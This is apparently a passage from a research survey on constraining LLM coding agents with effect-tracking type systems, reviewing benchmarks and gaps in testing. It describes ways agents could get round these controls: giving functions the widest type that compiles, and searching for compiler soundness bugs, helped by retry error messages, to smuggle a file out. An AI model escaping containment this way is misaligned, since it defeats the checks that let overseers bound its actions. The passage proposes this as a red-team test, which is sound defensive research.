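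*Multi-LCB* (2026) tested models on 1,055 problems in each of 12 languages, including Scala. The strongest model in its published ranking, a large Qwen3 model with reasoning, solved 85.6% in Python and 66.1% in Scala. A smaller Qwen3 model solved 80.6% in Python and 50.6% in Scala. Compared with these results, TACIT's low retry rates are encouraging, especially because it uses an experimental form of Scala that is rare in training data. However, its programs were short and mostly combined functions described in the prompt.

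There seems to be no published test of models writing Koka. The nearest evidence comes from much stranger languages. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), six agents worked in four esoteric languages, including Brainfuck, whose only commands are eight punctuation marks. The strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly.

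An agent could use the same trick for Koka, and the compiler would still check the resulting Koka program. But the agent would also need somewhere to run Python, which Koka's types don't restrict. The host program would have to provide a sandbox with no access to the user's files or the network.

Koka should be much easier for a model to write than Brainfuck, because it has ordinary functions and variables and the model can leave out the effect types. Its small library and few public examples are probably bigger obstacles. Training could also help. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a way to train models in almost any language by reinforcement learning, using problems whose answers a program can check. Odersky and colleagues suggest this kind of training for Scala's tracked capabilities.

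All these language tests use puzzles that need almost no side effects beyond reading input and printing a result. They show whether a model can satisfy an ordinary type checker, but not whether it can organize a larger program so that only a few functions touch files or the network.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments had an agent write or maintain a large codebase under effect checks. ELBA's agents write single expressions, and those in TACIT and LACUNA write short pieces of code. In a project with hundreds of modules, a new effect deep inside one function can change the types of many others. An agent might handle this well, or it might give every function the widest type that compiles. With the widest types, the program would still satisfy the outer bound but lose the finer limits inside it.

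The agents also ran only for short periods. LACUNA's retail conversations averaged 5.7 customer messages and 26.7 tool calls, and each BrowseComp-Plus question had a ten-minute limit. An agent that works for days would read from many more sources. Under a policy like ELBA's, it would gradually lose privileges unless it kept each risky read in a separate sub-agent. It would also have more reasons to ask for a wider bound, and no experiment measured how often people would approve such requests or whether they would be right to do so.

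The most serious gap is that nobody asked a strong model to look for bugs in the compiler, such as a program that it accepts even though the program's type is false. The attacks in these tests tried to get a model to request something forbidden, so the compiler only had to recognize an ordinary violation. LACUNA's separate set of about 400 compiler tests all passed, but they cover the kinds of mistakes that agents commonly make. Programs with false types have gotten past GHC before, and Scala's capture checking and safe mode are still experimental.

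The retry loop could even help with such a search, because each rejected program uses up only tokens and the error message shows the attacker which rule stopped it. A realistic test would give a capable model the compiler's source code, a large budget and a harmless marked file, and ask it to get the contents out. The test should also record how many attempts the model needed, because a host program can limit retries and alert someone when an agent keeps submitting code that breaks the bound.
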